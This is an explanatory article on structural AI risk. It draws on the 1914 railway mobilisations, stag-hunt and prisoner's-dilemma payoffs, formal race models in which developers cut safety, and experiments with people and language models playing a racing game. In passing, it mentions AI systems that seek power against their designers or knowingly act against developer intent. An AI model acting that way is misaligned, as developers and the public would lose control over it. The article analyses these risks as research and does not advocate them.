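# How AI can put careful decision-makers under pressure to make costly or risky choices

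## How can AI cause harm when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the science and technology of machines that process information in sophisticated ways, such as by recognising faces, driving cars, translating languages and, more recently, writing software and acting on a person's behalf. Most discussion of its dangers has dealt with misuse, such as faking a politician's voice or automating fraud, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting someone.

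AI can also cause harm when nobody misuses it and nothing malfunctions. It can change what people gain by acting first, what they know about their rivals, how long they have to decide and who depends on whom. Competent, well-meaning people may then find that their best remaining option is costly or dangerous.

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced this idea to AI policy. They argued that explanations based on misuse or accident focus on the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Remedies then focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, limits on plainly dangerous tools and punishment for the guilty. A structural explanation covers the earlier conditions that made the last step likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche. On a steep enough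 slope, if one skier hadn't set the snow moving, another soon would have, so it is more useful to know how the slope got so steep than which skier was responsible.

Structure here means the incentives, information, timing and balance of power within which people choose. Structural pressure is a feature of the situation that makes a costly or risky choice the best one open to an actor who would prefer to avoid it. Structural risk is the chance of harm that comes mainly from such pressure rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. The word "mainly" makes the boundary vague, and researchers have drawn it in different places.

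Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish how AI changes the situations in which people choose from how existing situations shape AI. In an example of the second, career and market pressures led Uber's engineers to switch off a self-driving car's emergency brake before a fatal crash in 2018. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) examine such pressures across whole organisations and argue that AI developers face the same dynamics that preceded the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

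AI can put pressure on careful decision-makers by changing their situation, and the AI may not be directly involved in the harm that follows. If AI helped one country track another's missiles, the second country's leaders might fear losing their second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack). That fear could push them to escalate a war in which no AI weapon was ever fired. In AI development, the changed situation also affects how the systems are built, because the prospect of very valuable systems changes what companies gain by hurrying.

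### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the First World War, which began before there were computers. On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and Austria-Hungary decided to punish Serbia for it. Russia backed Serbia, Germany backed Austria-Hungary, and France had an alliance with Russia. Within six weeks all five countries were at war.

None of these armies could fight at full strength straight away, because reservists first had to report to depots, travel by rail to stations near the frontier and march the rest of the way. France needed some 10,000 trains for this, according to the historian David Stevenson, cited in Ham's *War by train timetable*. With that many trains running to interlocking schedules, a government could not easily mobilise only part of its army or pause once it had started, so it had to decide quickly and all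 at once.

Germany had the most to lose from a late start. It had enemies on two sides, and General Alfred von Schlieffen's plan relied on Germany mobilising faster than Russia. Most of the army would go west and defeat France before the Russians were ready. Each day that Russia prepared and Germany did not left Germany less time to defeat France.

According to *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984), Russia ordered preliminary measures on 25 and 26 July 1914, a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary on 29 July and a full one on 30 July. France took preliminary measures over the same days. Germany opened its campaign with a surprise attack on Liège, a Belgian rail junction whose tunnels and bridges it needed intact. General Joffre warned the French cabinet that every day of delay in calling up reservists would mean losing ten to twelve miles of territory. Moltke, the German chief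 of staff, urged Austria to mobilise because every hour made things worse.

Many of them also thought an enemy could prepare in secret, at least briefly. They had some reason to, since Austria had mobilised in Galicia in 1912 without Russian intelligence noticing. Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, hoped to hide Russia's general mobilisation from Germany, but the German ambassador arrived at the foreign ministry that morning holding one of the red posters that announced it.

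Van Evera generalises from this material that the incentive to move first depends on how secretly a side can prepare, how far the secret head start shifts the ratio of forces, and how much territory that shift allows the side to take or hold. Moving first gains nothing if any of these is zero. When all three are large, a government that wants only to defend itself has a reason to mobilise, and its neighbour has a reason to mobilise before it does.

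The boldest version of the story is A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969), in which railway timetables "imposed" the war on Europe's statesmen. Other historians have disputed it. According to *War Planning*, a Cambridge volume on the plans of 1914, there was never one fixed and binding plan, and anxious, poorly informed people kept making revisions, sometimes at the last minute. Van Evera accepts that leaders felt great pressure to go first but denies that the technology justified it. He argues that they felt this pressure because they wrongly believed attackers had the advantage. Railways, like barbed wire and the machine gun, had strengthened the defender, and leaders who understood this could have let a rival go first without fearing ruin.

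Scholars also disagree about what the governments wanted. In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany bore the main responsibility for the war. In the forum *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), Marc Trachtenberg replies that Fischer neglected how far German generals were reacting to Russia's early measures, which endangered the Schlieffen Plan. But Trachtenberg also argues that the danger of war gave governments a reason to compromise, so military preparations did not simply overwhelm diplomacy. He adds that the continental powers gave remarkably little thought to the terms of a settlement. Dale Copeland answers that Germany preferred a continental war in 1914 to a limited punishment of Serbia, because Russia would soon be too strong to beat. If Copeland is right, the exact order of the mobilisations does little to explain the war.

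How well this example shows structural pressure depends on whose account is right. On Copeland's account, Germany was not under structural pressure, since its leaders were not trying to avoid the war. Russia and France fit the definition better, because they preferred peace and mobilised only when they expected war within days. But on this account German policy put them in that position, and the railways only shortened the time they had. On Trachtenberg's account, the pressure ran in both directions. Mitchell's *The Great Train Race* (1992) argues more modestly that railways quickened the competition between France and Germany even if they did not lead directly to war, which is probably the most this example can show. The National Interest's *The Great War* treats the timetable theory as mistaken but still credits it with considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

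Of Van Evera's arguments, the one about belief applies best to AI. Governments act on what they think a technology can do, so a state that expects AI to give its rival a decisive head start is under the same pressure whether or not it is right.

### Restraint, trust and the payoff for going first

Robert Jervis, who introduced the historians' forum, used to explain the prisoner's dilemma on the first day of his course on world politics. In the dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Jervis recalled that now and then a student would ask the structural question, "Who put the people in this situation?"

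Externalities can lead to harmful choices even without competition. An externality is an effect of a choice, good or bad, on someone other than the chooser. Carbon emissions are a familiar example, since the emitter gets the energy and everyone shares the warming. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this idea to an AI system that might turn out to seek power against its designers' wishes. Deploying it can be rational for one company and still be very bad in expectation for society, because most of the possible damage would fall on others. One more deployment may also add only a little to the total danger, so each company can correctly conclude that its own decision matters little.

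Rivalry adds a problem of trust. Rivals can face what is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can bring down a stag together but lose it if one of them runs off after a hare. Restraint is each side's best choice if the other side restrains itself too, so a side that abandons restraint does so because it fears the other is about to.

The table uses invented numbers to show how a change in the situation can make restraint a mistake. Two rivals, either companies or states, each choose between holding back and rushing ahead with something risky. Each number is the value of a result to one side, by that side's own standards.

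| | The rival holds back | The rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | 4 | 0 |
| This side rushes | 3 | 2 |

This is a stag hunt. Both sides do best when both hold back, but a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average, and rushing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Holding back is better when 4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* must be above two-thirds.

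Now suppose a new technology raises the payoff for moving first against a restrained rival from 3 to 3.5. By the same calculation, a leader now needs to be 80% confident that the rival will hold back before doing the same. Take a cautious leader who thinks the chance is 75%. Holding back is worth 3 to this leader, both before and after the change. Rushing used to be worth 2.75 but is now worth 3.125, so the leader switches to rushing. If the other leader reasons in the same way, both rush and get 2 each, instead of the 4 each they would have got if both had held back.

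For any first-mover payoff *T* below 4, the required trust is 2/(6 − *T*). At 4 and above, a leader can't tolerate any doubt about the rival. At 5, restraint never pays, even against a rival who is certain to hold back, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Both leaders have the same values as before and still prefer joint restraint to a joint rush, but moving first would now get them more.

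A harsher penalty for being left behind can raise the required trust as much as a larger prize does. If the first-mover payoff stays at 3 and the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −2, the required trust again rises from 67% to 80%. A leader with no interest in winning may therefore rush only to avoid being left behind.

Trust itself can also fall. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps make another less safe and prompt it to respond. Measures that Russian leaders could consider prudent in early July 1914 could look to German leaders like preparation for an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether AI will make defensive and offensive moves harder to tell apart. If it does, each side's honest precautions lower the other's estimate of *p*, even though the payoffs stay the same. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* describes how the effect can reinforce itself. One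 competitor accepts more risk to gain or keep a lead, the others have to match it or drop out, and their response gives the first a reason to accept even more.

The model is crude. It assumes that the rivals choose only once and can't talk, inspect each other or punish a broken promise, though real rivals can often do some of these things. It also assumes that they know the numbers, which people in a crisis have to guess.

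### What AI can change

AI can alter payoffs, information, the time available to decide, relative power and mutual dependence. Most proposed examples touch more than one of these.

AI can change payoffs by making a prize larger or an action easier. If AI gives large companies growing advantages of scale, coming second in a market is worth less, and competition starts to look like a contest with one winner. If AI makes personal data easier to collect and sell, a company that respects privacy gives up more income by doing so. Many analysts also worry that AI will help cyberattackers more than defenders, which would raise the reward for breaking into a rival's systems before a conflict starts.

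Accurate predictions often help, but they can also cause harm even when everyone responds to them sensibly. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical AI model which predicts that in five years maize yields will fall by 20% in a region that grows a tenth of the world's crop, a loss of about 2% of world production. The forecast could help governments change how farmers use the land and arrange food supplies early. But anyone holding maize could also infer that the price is likely to rise, so growers may hoard, and prices may jump well before any harvest fails. During the 2008 food crisis, large exporting countries banned maize exports, which made matters worse elsewhere. In the hypothetical case, the roughly 820 million people who already lacked secure access to food would suffer most. A powerful country that learned its own soil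 would degrade faster than a weaker neighbour's would also have a motive to take land.

Leaders need time to check whether they can trust a rival. In a month they can send envoys, wait for intelligence and see whether the rival's troops go home, but if they have only an hour, they have to act on a first guess. If AI lets one side detect, plan and strike faster, the other side loses time in which it might have learned that no attack was coming.

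Countries may also worry about how AI will change the balance of power. Van Evera distinguishes a pre-emptive war, in which a side gains by moving first, from a preventive war, in which it attacks now to avoid a harder fight later. German planners had a reason for preventive war in 1914 because they feared that Russian rearmament would peak in 1917. A country that expects AI to give its rival a large and lasting lead has a similar reason to act early, even if the rival has no hostile plans now.

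Dependence on others also restrains people. An employer who needs skilled workers has to bargain with them, and a government that needs its citizens' labour and taxes has to keep some of their goodwill. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention that AI might make it steadily more attractive to replace labour with capital. An employer could do this only because competitors had already cut their costs, without wanting to weaken anyone, and the workers would still lose bargaining power.

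### A perspective or a class of risks

Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure first of all as a perspective that one can take on any risk, including an accident or a case of misuse. They advise against adding structural risk as a third category alongside those two. Suppose researchers release a language model because their careers reward publication, and someone else uses it to produce misinformation. The harm involves malice, so it counts as misuse, but it also has a structural cause in the rewards for publishing. Clarke and Whittlestone therefore see little sense in asking what share of all AI risk is structural. They think it is better to ask how much structural causes contribute to a particular risk, and how far a change in incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

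They do keep two loose groups, which correspond to the questions in the 2019 article. The first, "AI risks with structural causes", includes unsafe shortcuts by developers. The second, "'Non-AI' risks partly caused by AI", includes nuclear war, privacy erosion and monopoly, where the harm itself need not involve an AI system.

Other writers have nonetheless treated structural risk as a separate category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side and cites Zwetsloot and Dafoe for the last. Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risk into prior structural causes, prior system causes and harmful feedback loops, but stresses that all of them connect to accidents and misuse. Whether structure is treated as a category or a perspective affects what counts as evidence. *How are AI agents used?*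 (2026), a study of software tools for AI systems that act on their own, describes the structural risks of such agents as mostly theoretical and not yet materialised. That is reasonable for a class of future harms from agents replacing human operators on a large scale, but it would be odd if structure were treated as a perspective, since incentives have already contributed to real accidents such as the Uber crash.

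Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "structural risks" differently again, although Dafoe is one of its authors. It names them as one of four areas of risk, along with misuse, mistakes and misalignment (an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent). Its summary defines structural risks as harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems and that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented. A later section defines them as harms that no human or AI intends and whose causes extend over so long that there is, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them.

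These definitions cover different cases. A nuclear crisis in which both sides fear a first strike could meet the summary's definition but not the later one, because leaders might have only minutes to decide. July 1914 is harder to classify because the crisis was short, but the railways and war plans behind it took decades to develop. The paper's examples also extend beyond structural pressure to include AI companions that draw people away from human relationships and the possibility that AI systems are conscious.

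The difference comes largely from purpose. Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they call for, and they say that their four areas can overlap and don't cover every risk. An AI developer can test a model or restrict access to it, but it cannot create by itself the norms and institutions that most structural problems require. Shah and colleagues therefore leave them out of scope, except to note that better alignment techniques would help regulators. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted policymakers to put more effort into those norms and institutions.

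The word "structural" can also suggest that nobody is to blame. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind paper's lead author, commented on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" sounds as if no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The definition of structural pressure doesn't require that reading, since a person can face strong pressure and still choose badly. Clarke later doubted that the categories were worth the trouble. In the comments on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke wrote that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture of all three.

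## When does a race lead developers to cut safety they value?

The pressure a race puts on developers to cut safety depends on how close the rivals are, how much each minds losing, and what each knows about the other. Researchers have studied this pressure using formal models, which represent a company's or country's situation with a few numbers, and have run one such race as an experiment with paid volunteers.

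Nearly all of this work assumes that time or resources spent making an AI system safer can't also be used to build it sooner or make it more capable. If a company tests a model for another month, its rival gets another month to catch up.

### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, and most later work starts from this model. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so more precautions mean a lower score, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The outcome then depends only on that team's safety level. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

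A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. Enmity in this sense doesn't require hatred. A company can have it only because it would lose its market to the winner.

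So no team wants a disaster, and unless enmity is at its maximum, each would rather see a rival succeed. They may still take very few precautions. Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost *s* − Δ to the laggard, because that is the chance that its AI would work. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard gains by undercutting the leader whenever

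*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore can't raise its safety above Δ/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, without giving the laggard a reason to overtake. Its safety settles at that ratio, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity, as in Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, so the race ends in disaster three times out of four. The laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05 to overtake. Overtaking would be worth slightly less than 0.05 to it, while letting the leader win is worth 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, so it doesn't try. If enmity is 0.4 instead, the leader's safety doubles to 0.5.

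This leaves both teams much worse off than if both took full precautions. The leader would still win, because it is more capable. With enmity at 0.8, it would get 1 instead of 0.25, and the laggard would get 0.2 instead of 0.05. But the laggard could then get almost 0.8 by lowering its safety to just under 0.8 and winning. The leader would have to cut a little to stay ahead, the laggard would cut a little more, and so on. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a ratchet, which stops only when the laggard has nothing left to gain.

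In this model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The danger also depends on how much a team gains by skimping on safety. Teams rarely cut precautions if skill matters far more than risk-taking, because doing so brings only a small advantage. If skill hardly matters, the only stable outcome is for teams to take no precautions.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams cut safety more when they know where they stand in a race. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. By their formulas, if neither team knows even its own capability, both take full precautions and no disaster happens. If each team knows only its own capability, the average risk of disaster is 33%. If both capabilities are public, it is 42%. A team that knows its rival is just behind can see exactly what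 it would gain by cutting safety, whereas without knowing where it stands it can't tell whether a cut would change who wins.

The later paper *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology, and finds that public information about their capabilities is, on balance, less risky than private information. States that learn each other's capabilities compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. The exception to the overall finding is a highly decisive race, in which a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

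These results can be reconciled. Armstrong and colleagues' race is as decisive as possible because the higher score always wins, however small the margin. If AI companies publish how capable their systems are, the effect on safety may depend on how much a small lead is worth. A company that would keep a good share of the market in second place has less to fear if it learns that it is slightly behind.

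### Laggards who deploy early

In the two-team race above, the laggard never deploys anything, but its threat to overtake pushes the leader to cut corners. In that model, a close race is therefore always worse than a lopsided one. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a different conclusion by letting the competitors wait and learn.

In the model, two states compete for a strategic advantage. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Waiting gives it a chance to learn how to get the same performance at less risk. A disaster harms both states and is worse for each than losing.

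A laggard has little reason to gamble if it is far behind, because its technology probably wouldn't win anyway, or if it is on good terms with the leader. Stafford and colleagues doubt that Britain would sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but think that Russia might. The dangerous laggard is hostile and fairly capable. Once its enmity multiplied by the effectiveness of its weaker technology passes a certain threshold, it will deploy that technology before learning how to do so safely. The leader may then take more risk as well, partly to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In these conditions, the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because although it will probably still deploy, it can do so with technology it understands better.

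In the same model, safety research can backfire. In one worked example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster, both states deploy it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits in the safest stable outcome. Above about 20%, the leader waits too. If researchers lower the risk from just above 17% to just below it, each deployment becomes slightly safer, but the laggard now has a reason to deploy, so the overall chance of disaster rises. Further improvements reduce the overall risk because both states are already deploying. Safety research is also more likely to help when enmity is high, because hostile states would deploy anyway.

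### Racing for a prize with negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) shows why a company might keep racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) even when it believes that success would do more harm than good. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at a wide range of mental work. In the paper's model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical number of companies, all of them keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the company that does it.

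Dziuda explained the reasoning to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

Suppose winning safely is worth 10 to a company, a catastrophe is worth −30, and a rival's safe success is worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe is 30%, achieving AGI has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30, or −2, so no company would start such a project alone. But if nine rivals are going ahead anyway, a company that stays out still faces the 30% chance of losing 30, an expected value of −9. Joining with a one-in-ten chance of being first raises that to −8.3.

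Joining the race makes sense for a company only if its entry barely changes the danger. If the tenth company's entry raised the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 33%, it would do better to stay out. With many companies in the race, each can reasonably think that its own effect is smaller than that. The company joins even though it counts its own ruin in full, whereas the earlier argument about externalities relied on most of the damage falling on other people. The model is also relevant to what governments could do about market structure and resources, and it could explain why the head of a company might sincerely ask for rules that slow everyone down while still racing.

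### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Many people describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. If they are right, no promise to pause can hold without enforcement. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be extremely unstable because the incentive to break out of it would be too great. The commentator Hunter Ash later argued that deterrence can't work unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%", because a country that has stopped building can't retaliate once its rival has won.

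*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes both men and answers them with a short calculation. Suppose winning with an AI that stays under control is worth *W*, losing to a rival's controlled AI is worth −*W*, a catastrophe is worth −*D*, and a joint pause is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the winner loses control of its AI, a side that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*. This is worse than pausing together when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*), which is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

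The table shows this for *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, with one catastrophe risk below the threshold and one above it. Each number is one side's expected value. If both sides build, each has an equal chance of winning.

| | 5% chance of catastrophe | 20% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| This side builds, the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This side pauses, the rival builds | −1.4 | −2.6 |

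At a 5% risk of catastrophe, building is better whatever the rival does, so the race is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, building alone is worse than pausing together, but pausing alone is still the worst result, so the race is a stag hunt. Ash's 50% is the right threshold only for someone who thinks catastrophe is no worse than winning is good.

The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, so fear of a rival's victory can't by itself turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But as in the earlier stag hunt, the worse losing would be, the more confident a side needs to be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. In the 20% case, a side should pause if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, it would need to be 62% confident. Aschenbrenner's worry about falling permanently behind therefore still counts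 against a pause, even if it doesn't make one impossible.

The threshold depends partly on what people want from winning. One commenter on the essay pointed out that a leader who expects superintelligence to save them from dying of old age could put a very high value on *W*, which raises the threshold. Each side also acts on its own estimate of *q*. If a developer believes its engineers are unusually careful, it may put the risk at 5% when its rival puts it at 20%. It would then want to build even if the rival was certain to pause.

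The essay also leaves out any option between building and not building. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) instead model the choice of pace in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. Countries going at the same pace have equal chances of getting there first, but a country at the baseline pace has a chance *x*, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose an amount *c* when AGI arrives.

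Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, a gain worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than the shared cost *c*, and a stag hunt, which is a coordination game, if it is smaller. For example, if being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and the slower country has a 25% chance of winning, accelerating alone gains 20. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma with a shared cost of 15 and a stag hunt with a shared cost of 30. Despite its title, the report gives much the same answer as the essay.

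In both games, a country that expects its rival to race should race too. In the RAND game, this is because both countries suffer the full shared loss as soon as one accelerates, so the second adds no danger by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues list this among the assumptions that others might change, and the result depends on it. If the second country added another 25 to the loss by accelerating, it would lose more than the 20 it gained, so it would do better to stay slow while its rival raced.

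They also consider a longer race in which AGI might arrive in any round and the countries earn something from their technology in the meantime. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, in which accelerating alone brings a net gain of 5. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will keep to the baseline pace as long as doing so earns it at least about 0.6 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 5 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI seems to come closer, and harder still if accelerating also earns more in the meantime, as it may for a company that sells each new model. Each country can make restraint easier by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does, but this works only if they can detect each other's acceleration.

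*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a gap in capability, since real rivals are rarely equal. In its model, a leading state and a lagging one can each pause or race, and racing is assumed to carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses without needing to trust the other. If they think it less bad, they may face a stag hunt, or both may race. Only some of the cases in which both race are prisoner's dilemmas. In the remaining outcome, the leader prefers to pause and the laggard races to take advantage of the leader's caution. This laggard resembles the hostile, capable one in Stafford and colleagues' model, and a treaty designed for two equal rivals would work badly here.

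Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on what the players believe about catastrophe, each other and the value of winning. It could be one for some pairs of rivals and a stag hunt for others, and it could shift from one to the other as opinions about the danger change.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had paid volunteers play a racing game. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company competing with one other participant. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2,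 and players who tied shared it.

Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of losing everything. A player who chose Unsafe in every round reached the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A player who chose it half the time had half that risk. Only a player who won or tied could lose everything this way.

Two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. A player who always chose Safe against a rival who always chose Unsafe could expect 5. If players had to make one choice for the whole race, the 60% and 90% versions would therefore be stag hunts. In the 10% version, both players did slightly better if both chose Unsafe, so there was little dilemma.

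Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but from the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected people's general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, and it did not. After seeing how the first participants behaved, they added a 10% group, which chose Unsafe somewhat more often, at 64%.

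The clearest of the other patterns they then looked for was that people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival chose Unsafe. People may cut safety because they see someone else doing it, but two bold players who happen to meet will also both choose Unsafe often, even if neither is reacting to the other. The researchers had registered beforehand a type of analysis that allows for such differences between pairs. In that type of analysis, the estimated effect was less than half as large and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

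The evidence about falling behind is weaker, although the paper's title refers to it. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, by contrast, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. People who are losing may well take more risks, as they often do in other contests, but this experiment gives only modest support for that idea.

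The design is also odd in that only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback. Someone could therefore play Safe once, copy an unsafe rival from then on, finish half a step behind and keep all their earnings from the rounds. At a maximum risk of 90%, this was a better plan than trying to win. If a dangerous AI threatened everyone, narrowly losing the race to build it would not protect a developer.

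### Language models playing the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models and the human participants played the two-player game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were relatively cautious, at 22% and 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54%.

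Behaviour differed even where the averages were similar. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's choices, which followed the model's position in the race more closely. Two of the Gemini models responded mainly to the level of risk. People also differed from one another much more than runs of the same model did.

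It isn't clear that the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17% of the time. The personality described in the prompt also affected how the models played. Changing it from the most cautious to the most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble made almost no difference.

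Adding competitors had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each new team usually increases the danger, but the payoffs in this game also changed with the number of players, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding competitors. A company would learn little about how its staff would behave in a race by asking a language model to play their part. If it let a model make such decisions, it would need to test that model with the instructions it planned to use.

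### From games to companies

The human experiment varied the level of risk but not the level of competition. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play came from racing and how much from the higher pay that Unsafe earned in every round. The stakes were a few pounds, and the risk fell on the player who took it. A real company has a board, employees who may object, customers, regulators and a reputation to lose, and its mistakes can hurt people outside the race.

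The formal models have a different weakness. Nobody has measured their most important inputs, such as how bad one AI company would consider another's success, or how much the risk of catastrophe rises when a company skips a month of testing. Without these figures, the models can predict the direction of a change's effect but not its size. Even the direction can differ between models. A close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it can be safer in Stafford and colleagues' model. If a company cuts its testing, someone can therefore find a model that explains the decision whether the company was level with its rivals or well behind them.

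The trade-off between safety and speed may also be weaker than the models assume. Customers may pay more for a reliable system, and a developer that finds faults early may spend less time repairing them later. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty development could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the hasty country down. They add that the second-place country might benefit from copying the leader. Either effect would reduce the reward for rushing, and a company that believed in these effects could put safety first without expecting to lose.

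Even a clear case of a company cutting safety tests during a race would not show that the race was the cause. Its managers might have cut the tests without any rival, because they were expensive or had come to seem useless. Identifying the cause takes evidence that no game can supply, such as which tests the company had planned, which it dropped and whether it dropped them after learning of a rival's move.

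## Have AI companies given up safety to keep pace with rivals?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have weakened some of their safety promises or made them more conditional since 2025. One of them, Anthropic, has openly given competition as a reason. But in 2026 Anthropic and its main rival, OpenAI, also slowed their work several times without any agreement that others would do the same.

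### What the policies allow if a rival is careless

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a voluntary policy on the most severe risks from their models, such as help with making biological weapons. These policies link levels of capability to safeguards. Under all three, the company's actions now depend partly on what other developers do.

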